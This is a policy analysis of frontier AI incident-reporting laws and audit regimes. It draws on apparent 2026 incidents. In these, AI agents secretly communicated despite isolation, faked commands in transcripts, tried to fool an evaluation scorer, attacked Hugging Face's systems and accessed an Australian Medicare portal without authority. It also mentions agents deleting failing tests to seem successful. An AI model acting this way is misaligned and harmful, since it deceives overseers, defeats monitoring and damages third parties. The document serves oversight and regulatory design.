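California, New York and Illinois list the same four kinds of critical safety incident in almost the same words (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate; Illinois General Assembly). The FRONTIER Act adopts the list but drops the injury requirement from two of the four kinds.

| Event | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
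|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, changes or steals model weights without authority | Only if death or bodily injury results | Always |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | If harm results | If harm results |
| Loss of control of the model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always |
| The model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and not in an evaluation designed to elicit it | The same |

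Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of Alder-4. Under the state laws, Alder does not have to report the theft until someone is hurt as a result. The injury might come a year later, and Alder might never learn that a stolen copy of its model played a part. Officials can do the most in the first few days, when they can warn other developers and look for the copy, but the injury requirement means that no report is due then.

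All four texts set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The second event therefore adds little, because a regulator would hear of harm on that scale from the news. The US House of Representatives text widens the definition slightly by adding cyber weapons to the list of weapons a model might help create.

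None of the four texts defines "loss of control". The AI Kill Switch Act does, but very broadly. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, a system is out of control if it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that includes a coding agent that deletes a failing test so that its program appears to work. Agents do this often enough that reporting every case would overwhelm any reporting office.

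The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice's timetable for reports also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, even if no one is hurt.

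The texts also treat testing differently. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act exclude only deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", even if a real company is the victim. The attack on Hugging Face and the breaches by Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's models all began in tests, so under this exclusion developers might not have to report most of the serious cases known from 2026.

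### The Hugging Face attack under each definition

| Text | Would OpenAI have had to report it? | What the answer turns on |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Uncertain | Whether the agents' deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably | The meaning of "loss of control" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not | The exclusions for testing and for systems not offered to third parties |
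| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably for GPT-5.6 Sol, uncertain for the research model | Whether the duty extends to a model that is not on the market |

Only California's law was in force in the United States that July, and it applies only if the models' training compute exceeded 10^26 operations. Even if it did, the first three kinds of incident wouldn't fit, because nobody has reported an injury or damage near $1 billion, so only deception remains. Some agents had faked commands in their transcripts, and many were looking for a way to fool the evaluation's scorer. OpenAI could not easily claim that the evaluation was designed to elicit deception, because it tested hacking. Still, either OpenAI or the government might win. OpenAI could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor, and that small tricks with transcripts don't demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe. A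 government lawyer would reply that hundreds of agents had just attacked a real company with no human directing them.

Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI's best argument would be that it never lost control, because it could shut the agents down and eventually did. This argument seems weak, since the company didn't know for three days what its agents were attacking. The weights clause might also apply if the control agents gained over a computing cluster extended to stored weights.

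The Kill Switch Act's sponsors cited the incident when they introduced their bill. Yet Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* notes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the bill's emergency powers, because it happened during testing. One could argue that the testing exception doesn't apply, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and the agents had left theirs. However, the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", which OpenAI could claim covered the whole run. The bill also applies to a company only through technology it offers to third parties, which would exclude the research model behind most of the attack.

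In Europe, an attack on another company's production systems appears to count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market, so OpenAI might have had to report only the smaller part that GPT-5.6 Sol played.

A law whose application to the year's best-known AI incident is this doubtful needs plainer words. A drafter could describe events that an engineer can recognise without a lawyer:

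> A developer shall report when it has reason to believe that, without authority:
>
> 1. a person or program has accessed, copied or changed the weights of a frontier model;
> 2. an agent working for the developer or its contractor has entered or altered someone else's computer system;
> 3. such an agent has kept acting after an instruction to stop, or has disabled, evaded or misled a safeguard.
>
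> The duty applies whether or not anyone suffers harm. It applies during tests, except to behaviour that a written test specification called for and that stayed inside the test environment.

The Hugging Face attack falls under the second item. Misuse by customers needs a separate clause with a severity test, because a service with millions of users faces attempted misuse every day.

### When the clock starts

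Governor Hochul's memo on signing New York's bill in December 2025 described a report due within 72 hours of the developer having "made or reached the determination" that an incident had occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Under that wording alone, a developer could delay the deadline by delaying its decision. It could take a month to decide that an incident had occurred and still comply by reporting within three days of deciding.

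The final law adds a second starting point, when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. But the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) joins the two with "or" and doesn't state which applies if they differ, so a developer might claim the later one. A court would probably reject this because it would make the reasonable-belief wording pointless, but adding "whichever is earlier" would settle the question. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act avoid the problem by using reasonable belief alone.

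California's reporting period starts when a developer discovers the incident, which could mean when staff see the event or when they realise that it meets the legal definition. OpenAI's case shows that these can be far apart in time.

| What OpenAI's staff learned (2026) | Report due after 72 hours | Report due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June: supposedly isolated agents were communicating | 30 June | 12 July |
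| 5 July: an intruder had administrator-level control of the software service | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI's agents were connected to the attack on Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. A 72-hour deadline would have produced a report before the attack began if it had run from either of the two earlier discoveries, but not if it had run from the third. The facts known at the earlier discoveries probably did not support a reasonable belief that any incident defined in the American texts had occurred. Under the clause suggested above, the June discovery would probably have required a report, because the agents were evading the isolation meant to keep them apart.

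Starting the clock at the first suspicion would be too early, since most alerts turn out to be harmless. European data protection authorities take a sensible middle position in their guidelines, which treat a company as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that one has happened and allow it to investigate briefly first. A frontier AI law could limit that investigation to, for example, 48 hours from when a person opens the alert.

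### How long to allow

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| California | Discovering the incident | 15 days |
| New York | A determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours |
| Illinois and the FRONTIER Act | A reasonable belief | 72 hours |
| The three states and the FRONTIER Act, for imminent danger to life or of serious injury | Discovering the danger | 24 hours |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Learning of the incident | 7 days |
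| AI Kill Switch Act | Becoming aware of the incident | 15 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Becoming aware that the model was involved | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that federal drafters cut the reporting deadline from 15 days in an earlier draft to 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act, and calls the change "probably a good call" after the events of July.

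The Code allows twice as long to report a death as to report a serious cybersecurity breach, because after a breach an intruder may still be inside the system, and an official who hears quickly can help limit the damage. When a death poses no continuing danger, careful investigation matters more than speed. Deadlines should therefore depend on how much harm someone could still prevent.

The 24-hour rules have two flaws. Developers must alert a suitable authority, but that could be a local police force that may not know what to do about an AI agent. The FRONTIER Act also requires its 72-hour report "except as provided" in the clause on imminent danger, so a developer could conclude that telling the police excuses it from telling the Under Secretary. Congress should require both reports.

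None of these American provisions requires the developer to tell the victim. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but another company might wait for legal advice. The developer should notify a victim within 24 hours of identifying it, because the victim can change passwords and close accounts faster than any regulator can.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's AI gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

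How much a deadline would have helped depends on when in August OpenAI found the access. Detection took 44 days and notice another 40 if OpenAI found it on 1 August, or 74 days and another 10 if it found it on 31 August. The table applies three of the periods above to both dates, counting days from 18 June.

| Time allowed from discovery | Notice due if discovered on 1 August | Notice due if discovered on 31 August |
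|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 4 August (day 47) | 3 September (day 77) |
| 7 days | 8 August (day 51) | 7 September (day 81) |
| 15 days | 16 August (day 59) | 15 September (day 89) |

Even with the 72-hour deadline, the government would have remained uninformed for at least 47 days. OpenAI's notice would have met a 15-day deadline if the company had discovered the access on 26 August or later. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to three saves at most 12 days, whereas detection took between half and nearly nine-tenths of the 84 days.

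A clock that starts at discovery also rewards a company for not searching its logs, just as it rewards one for keeping sparse logs. A mandate should therefore require the search as well as the report:

> At least once a week, a developer shall search its event records for any outside connection, use of credentials or access to weights that no permission covers. It shall record who examined each result and when. For any reporting deadline, the developer is treated as knowing what a required search would have shown.

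If OpenAI had searched by 25 June, found the access and reported it within 72 hours, the government would have heard by 28 June, ten days after the access happened. This assumes the access would have stood out in the records. If the system had permission to browse the web, a visit to a government portal might have looked ordinary until the system did something only an authorised user should do. Weekly searches can also miss whole categories of runs, as Anthropic's first search of its transcripts did.

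The last sentence of the clause will be the most contested, because it holds a company responsible for something none of its staff had seen. Limiting it to searches the law specifies makes this fairer, because a developer that ran the required search properly and missed a well-hidden intrusion would not be late in reporting it.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, either because a safeguard worked or through luck. New York originally planned to collect reports of some near misses. Best Law Firms' *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies* explains that the original bill's definition of a safety incident included certain events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and that these had to be reported within 72 hours of discovery. These events included a model acting on its own initiative and a critical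 failure of technical controls. OpenAI's message board would have been a strong candidate for both in late June, two weeks before the attack. The amendments replaced this definition with California's narrower list.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House on 25 June 2026, would require the developers it covers to report "dangerous capabilities, security breaches, and safety incidents" to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. A dangerous capability is something a model can do, not an event, so a developer might have to report a test result before anything had gone wrong. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* adds that the Commerce Department would decide which models the law covers. That would make the law flexible,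 but nobody would know who had to report until the department had decided.

A Federation of American Scientists proposal for a national hub would use two OECD terms: an "AI incident" has caused harm, while an "AI hazard" could plausibly lead to harm. The distinction is useful because a law can set different duties for each. But "plausibly" is too loose for a mandatory rule with penalties, since almost any flaw in a powerful model could plausibly lead to harm.

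A voluntary reporting programme can use vaguer terms than a mandatory one. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a bill that would direct NIST, the federal standards institute, to run a voluntary programme for AI vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws, with a national database. This would give outside researchers somewhere to report weaknesses they find, but developers have less reason to volunteer evidence against themselves.

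The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a better model for developers. It requires companies to document every breach of personal data, including those too minor to report, so that the regulator can later check the companies' judgement. A frontier developer could keep a similar register of near misses, give the totals in its quarterly return and open the register to auditors. It would report a near miss individually only when a safeguard had failed and luck had prevented the harm.

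Since 1976, pilots in the United States have sent accounts of their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally doesn't fine a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. A frontier AI law could likewise bar penalties based only on a developer's admissions in a near-miss report, while still punishing false reports and failures to report. However, removing names would conceal developers' identities much less well than pilots', because there are so few frontier developers.

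### A short first report, then corrections

Three days is too short for a full investigation. OpenAI was still finding checkpoints to shut down nine days after it traced the attack to its own agents, and Anthropic missed a breach in its first disclosure. If a law required a complete account within 72 hours, developers would either guess or not report at all.

The state laws sensibly require only a few details at first, namely the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the event involved internal use. But a developer that later learns more only "may" file an amended report. If Alder reports that one agent entered one outside server, and finds a week later that forty agents entered twelve, these provisions don't require it to correct the record. The rules against misleading statements might not require a correction either, because the first report was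 honest when Alder wrote it.

By contrast, the AI Incident Reporting Act would require updates as new information appears, as PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* summarises it. The Code of Practice sets dates. Signatories update an unresolved incident at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A drafter could combine these into three stages:

| Stage | When | What it contains |
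|---|---|---|
| First notice | By the incident deadline | What staff saw and when, which model, whether it has stopped, who may be affected and a contact who will answer the telephone |
| Updates | Within 72 hours of learning that an earlier statement was materially wrong, and every four weeks | Corrections, newly found victims, and the number of runs searched and still to search |
| Final report | Within 60 days of resolving the incident | Cause, full timeline, why detection took as long as it did, and the changes made |

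Staff should be able to write "not yet known" in any field of the first notice except the contact. The notice should also include the identifiers of the affected runs so the regulator can ask for the right logs. Correcting an honest mistake should never count as an admission that the first notice broke the law.

### Too many reports or too few

Breach reporting under the GDPR gives some idea of how companies will behave. A company must report a personal data breach within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Four months after the rule took effect, James Dipple-Johnstone, then the UK's deputy information commissioner, said his office was taking about 500 calls a week, and that roughly a third of them concerned matters that didn't need reporting. Companies were reporting to be safe. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting the duty to high-risk breaches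 and extending the deadline to 96 hours.

The evidence of under-reporting comes from before reporting was mandatory. In 2022 the FBI secretly gained access to the network of Hive, a criminal group that locked organisations' data and demanded ransoms, so it could check how many of Hive's victims had reported the attacks. Its director, Christopher Wray, said in January 2023 that only about 20% had reported to law enforcement. Such figures are rare because it is usually impossible to count the incidents that companies keep to themselves.

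Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022 to improve on voluntary reporting. It requires companies in sectors such as energy and water to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The duty begins only when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issues a final rule, and the agency did not propose one until April 2024, so the act is better evidence about how to draft a reporting duty than about its results. The agency estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations and produce about 210,000 reports over eleven years. Many in industry objected that the proposal was too broad.

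CIRCIA also makes reporting safer for the company. Regulators generally can't base an enforcement action on information they obtained solely through a report, and a plaintiff can't use the report as evidence in court. The agency can subpoena a company that it believes has failed to report. This combination seems suitable for an AI law too, as long as the protection covers only the report and not the underlying logs.

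Over-reporting is a much smaller problem for frontier AI than for personal data, because only a handful of developers would file reports. If ten companies each sent 30 unnecessary notices a year, one official could read them all, and the regulator could ask the company that sent the most to send fewer. Under-reporting is harder to correct, because the regulator can't ask about an incident it doesn't know about. Drafters should therefore prefer a slightly broad definition to a slightly narrow one.

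The definition of a reportable incident can still be too broad. A law that made every sign of internet access reportable would have hidden Anthropic's four real breaches among the 9.2 million transcripts its first scan flagged.

### Triage

A developer has to sort its alerts before it can meet any of these deadlines, and the regulator has to sort the reports it receives. Sorting will be easier for both if they use the same levels.

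| Level | Example | First notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Danger to life | An agent is changing settings in a hospital's systems | Immediately, and within 24 hours at most, to emergency services, the victim and the regulator |
| 2. Intrusion, stolen weights or an agent that won't stop | The Hugging Face attack or the Medicare portal | 24 hours to the victim, 72 hours to the regulator |
| 3. A safeguard failed, with no known harm outside the company | The agents' message board in June | 7 days to the regulator |
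| 4. A safeguard worked | A network control blocks an agent's connection and the agent gives up | An entry in the register and a total in the quarterly return |

The level 3 deadline is seven days because, counting from 27 June, a report about the message board would have been due on 4 July, a week before the attack. With a 15-day deadline, it would not have been due until 12 July, in the middle of the attack.

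Staff will be tempted to choose the lower level. The law should require them to use the higher one when unsure, let them downgrade an incident later without penalty, and make them record who chose the level and on what evidence. The regulator should be able to change the level. Under this table, Google could not have withheld its model's three breaches on the ground that its safety checks had worked, because the model had already entered other companies' systems.

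Alder's overnight connection shows how an incident might be classified. When the on-call engineer opens the alert at 15:05 UTC on 9 March, she first stops the run and restores the network policy. Then she looks at the file that was sent out. If it contains ordinary test output and went to the public test server that the policy exception was meant for, the incident is level 3, because a safeguard failed but nobody outside Alder was harmed. The report is due on 16 March.

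If the file contains a password for the store where Alder keeps its model weights, she should treat the incident as level 2 until she can confirm from the weight-access log that nobody has used the password. The notice to the regulator is then due by 15:05 on 12 March. She can write it in ten minutes, with "not yet known" in most fields, and use the rest of the three days to investigate.

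## Check the records through audits and inspections

After the engineer sends her notice, the regulator still has only Alder's account of what happened on 9 March. Someone outside Alder has to test that account, and they can ask any of three questions. The alert about run 8841, for example, went unopened for 4 hours and 51 minutes. Suppose Alder promises in its framework that a person will open every serious alert within 24 hours.

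| Check | Question | Verdict on this alert |
|---|---|---|
| Log check | Are the records complete and accurate? | Pass, because the log has both the time of the alert and the time the engineer opened it |
| Compliance audit | Did Alder do what its framework and the law require? | Pass, because she opened it well within 24 hours |
| Adequacy assessment | Does the framework reduce the risk enough? | Probably fail, because an agent can do a lot of damage in 24 hours |

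A compliance audit is easier to pass when a developer commits to less in its framework. It is also unreliable if the logs are incomplete, because the missing records may be the ones that show a breach. US lawmakers have written most about compliance audits, less about whether frameworks are adequate, and almost nothing about checking logs.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois was the first state to make large frontier developers hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. It did so despite strong opposition from the Trump administration, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

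The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. But the Illinois General Assembly text from before final passage doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a firm that earns $5 million a year advising Alder on tax could also audit it. The audit section also doesn't require developers to change auditors after a number of years.

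In Illinois, auditors may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including the unredacted versions of anything the developer has published. The FRONTIER Act also gives auditors access to personnel and systems. An Illinois auditor who wanted to question an engineer or search a live server would have to argue that this counted as access to materials.

The lead auditor signs a report that covers:

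- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and how to improve
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority
- who did the work, and any conflicts of interest
- the methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed

Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to make sure its staff do what it has promised. The part of the report that covers them may be the most valuable. An auditor who read Alder's change record C-1904 would see that nobody checked the new network policy after it took effect, and that the approver never saw which runs it covered. Those weaknesses would matter even if no agent had used the open connection. Latham & Watkins suggests that developers prepare by documenting how staff escalate incidents, how they manage changes and how the board oversees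 catastrophic risk.

However, the audit tests compliance only with "this Section", which covers frameworks, release reports, quarterly summaries and false statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so an auditor would not have to check that Alder reported each one within 72 hours. The auditor would still look at incidents indirectly, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them. Latham & Watkins describes the audit as covering the Act's requirements generally, which is probably what most readers would expect. A drafter can remove the doubt by also naming the incident section.

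Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and release the redacted report to the public and the state. The section sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a slow audit of 2028 could reach the public in 2030. A fixed deadline, such as 1 July of the following year, would prevent that.

### Federal auditors and licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would require a similar annual compliance audit. Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the verifier would continually assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, and could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

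Continuous access is much better than a yearly visit. An auditor who arrived at OpenAI in early 2027 would have read about the agents' message board months after the attack, but a verifier with access in June 2026 could have read the messages as the agents wrote them.

The standard for adequacy is harder to apply. Safeguards would be adequate if they ensured that a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A verifier might have to weigh faster drug research against a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that kills hundreds of people. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree, and a developer would have reason to hire the more optimistic one. The Under Secretary's licensing rules could help by prescribing a method. The bill would also require the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether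 verifiers remained independent of the industry.

### California's voluntary scheme and the November proposals

California has passed two laws on auditors, but neither requires anyone to hire one. Under SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write criteria for designating verification organisations and procedures for suspending them. *SB 813* (2026), as published on GovBuddy, states that nothing in the chapter requires a developer to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit.

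The law also limits the legal benefit of passing an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. According to the summary preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Dropping the presumption removed a reason for developers to volunteer for audits, but it also stopped them from using a certificate to shift the burden of proof to the injured person.

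The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry by January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. The legislature weakened one of the law's independence rules. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, while the final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, according to the digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

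On 18 November California released recommendations that would make outside checks compulsory. The state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It would license verification organisations and could revoke their licences. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that officials might assign evaluators to companies, and that developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that regulators would receive the verifiers' findings unredacted. Illinois does not require this.

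None of this is binding until the legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

### Embedded evaluators

Companies have meanwhile begun to let evaluators in voluntarily. In September, after Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access" too. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

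- Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

This access, which includes unreleased models, source code and training data, is deeper than outsiders usually get but much less than an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell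 OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, sets out the terms on which Apollo can publish. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI refuses. That last right is worth copying into law, since a published refusal would help a regulator decide what to investigate.

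OpenAI links these agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact it signed in September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. On 3 December the six agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement reported by the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, finds a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, though her own firm sells AI assurance and stands to gain from stricter rules on who may do the work.

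### The Commission's information requests

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can check compliance without waiting for an auditor. It can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed for the check. It must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline, and it can fine a provider that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If documents aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the source code. It sent its first binding requests in August 2026.

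The power to inspect a developer's records is useful during an incident, when a yearly audit is no help, but officials have to know what to ask for. The Illinois audit section gives state officials no comparable power.

| Scheme | Main question | Compulsory? | Access to records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Compliance | Yes | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit |
| FRONTIER Act audit | Compliance | If Congress passes it | Materials, records, personnel and systems |
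| FRONTIER Act verifier | Adequacy | If Congress passes it, for very large developers | Unredacted records at any time |
| California SB 813 | Mainly adequacy | No | Left to the developer and the verifier |
| California's November proposals | Compliance with state standards, and adequacy | If the legislature agrees | Sufficient access to test the model |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Adequacy, on agreed topics | No | Selected models, data and staff |
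| European Commission | Compliance | Yes | Documents on request, and the model if necessary |

### An audit of Alder's logs

None of these schemes prescribes how to check a log. Suppose an auditor arrives at Alder in March 2028 to review the year 2027.

She begins with the compute ledger, because it determines which models the other records have to cover. Alder's cloud bills show 262 million chip-hours from March to August, a total the regulator has confirmed with the provider. The ledger assigns 209 million of them to training Alder-5. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, that comes to 3 × 10^26 operations, which matches the plan in Alder's first quarterly return. Records from the job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips, show another 45 million chip-hours used for agent runs and experiments.

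That leaves 8 million chip-hours. In that time, the chips could have performed about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, enough to train a model above the EU threshold. They may have been idle or running jobs that crashed, in which case the scheduler's error records should show it. Otherwise, the ledger may be missing a model.

Next she follows one decision from test to approval. She chooses the public release of Alder-5 on 9 November. She found it in the news rather than on a list from Alder, which could leave out awkward cases.

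| Record | Entry | What it tells her |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the released model | Matches checkpoint 0951, saved on 2 November | Which version customers received |
| Evaluation results | Full tests of checkpoint 0940, finished on 20 October | Alder tested an earlier version |
| Training log | Further fine-tuning between the two checkpoints | The model changed after the tests |
| Framework | Repeat the safety tests after any fine-tuning | Alder broke its own rule |
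| Approval record | A named officer approved the release on 5 November, having seen only the October results | The approver didn't know about the change |

The auditor now has a deviation to report, which she would have missed with only a checklist because the test, approval and release were in the right order. She can also ask Alder to run the missing tests on checkpoint 0951, which will show whether the lapse mattered.

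Then she selects some agent transcripts at random, using her own random numbers, and checks each against the hashes that Alder lodged at the time to confirm that nobody has altered it. She also pulls every run that reached an outside address without permission, every run that touched model weights and every alert that staff dismissed. Because C-1904 exposed 2,300 runs, she searches all of them for outside connections. Alder's return reported three agents outside their permissions that quarter, so if she finds a fourth, the return was wrong.

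Finally, she looks for missing records. Events in each run are numbered in order, so a jump from 56 to 58 means one is missing. The first-quarter return reported one outage at a network gateway, and she checks the logging system's stop and restart entries for others. But if the system never records a certain kind of event, the numbering won't show a gap. To test for this, she has an agent perform harmless actions at times she doesn't announce to the logging team, then checks that each one appears in the log. If the log misses 5% of such events, 59 test actions give her a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

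### How many records to check

The number 59 comes from a short formula. If a fraction *p* of the records is faulty and the auditor draws *n* at random, then

chance of finding at least one faulty record = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of records are faulty, each random draw has a 99% chance of missing a faulty one. The chance that every draw misses is 98.01% for two draws and just under 5% for 299.

| Share of records that are faulty | Random records needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
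|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Dividing three by the fault rate gives the approximate sample size needed. The size of the log hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. Alder writes about 47 billion event records a year, and an auditor can test for a 1% fault rate by sampling 299 of them, just as well as in a log of a million.

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every fault she sees. If she notices only 80% of them, she needs 373 records to test for a 1% fault rate. The formula also assumes that she draws records from the whole year. If she takes all 299 from one night, the result applies only to that night.

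A clean sample can still miss many faulty records. If an auditor finds no faults in 2,995 records, they can be fairly confident that the fault rate is below 0.1%, but 0.1% of Alder's records is still 47 million. That may be acceptable for wrong timestamps, but the sample offers no reassurance about break-ins, because even one is too many.

A sample must be very large to catch rare events. An auditor would have had to read about 89,000 of the 141,006 test runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the three breaches that Anthropic found in July, again assuming one run for each breach. A search for connections to public addresses can cover every run and takes far less work than reading them.

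Serious events therefore need targeted searches for the traces they would leave in the logs, such as an outside address, a new credential, a copied weight file or a disabled monitor. But a search can miss events if nobody thinks of the right thing to look for, as Anthropic's incomplete first search showed, so the auditor should also read a random sample of the runs that her searches didn't flag. The sample may well reveal a category of runs she overlooked, though it won't find a lone hidden break-in.

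### Few auditors, and who pays them

These audits require people who understand both auditing and frontier models, and there aren't many. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois requirements to significantly limit the number of candidates at first, since financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. Firms that already audit cybersecurity could develop the expertise over time.

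The shortage looks manageable because so few companies are covered. If ten developers each needed a team the size of Apollo's for four months a year, they would need the equivalent of 20 full-time people in total. Conflicts of interest are a harder problem, because the best candidates already work with the developers. An organisation that helped Alder design its tests shouldn't later judge whether those tests were any good.

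Payment is the more serious objection. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that they are invited back, CalMatters reports. METR took no fee for its Hugging Face investigation, so the pressure isn't only about money. Illinois and SB 813 both ban fees that depend on the result, but that doesn't remove auditors' incentive to be hired again.

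California's proposal to have officials assign the evaluators deals with this directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) takes a similar line, proposing a central body to accredit and fund evaluators because safety claims now rest on the companies' own tests or on vendors they select. A drafter could put the idea into two sentences:

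> The regulator shall appoint each developer's auditor from the register, for no more than three years, and pay the auditor from fees collected from developers. The auditor shall send its full report to the regulator and the developer on the same day.

A regulator can also choose badly, and an official who dislikes a company could assign it the harshest auditor on the list. Random assignment among qualified firms would reduce that risk. Developers would still pay for the audits, but they couldn't reward a friendly auditor with another contract.

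### Compliance without safety

A dangerous company may get a good report even from an honest, expert audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Miranda Bogen, who leads the organisation's AI governance work, argues that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour without other tools to back them up, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

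The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an outside audit every year. The first reports appeared in late November 2024. Under the audit rules, each platform gives its auditor the benchmarks it used to judge its own compliance. Auditors don't have to accept these benchmarks, but where the law is vague, the company's own reading is a natural place to start. In some of the first reports, auditors also gave no opinion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, which were often the ones the public cared about most.

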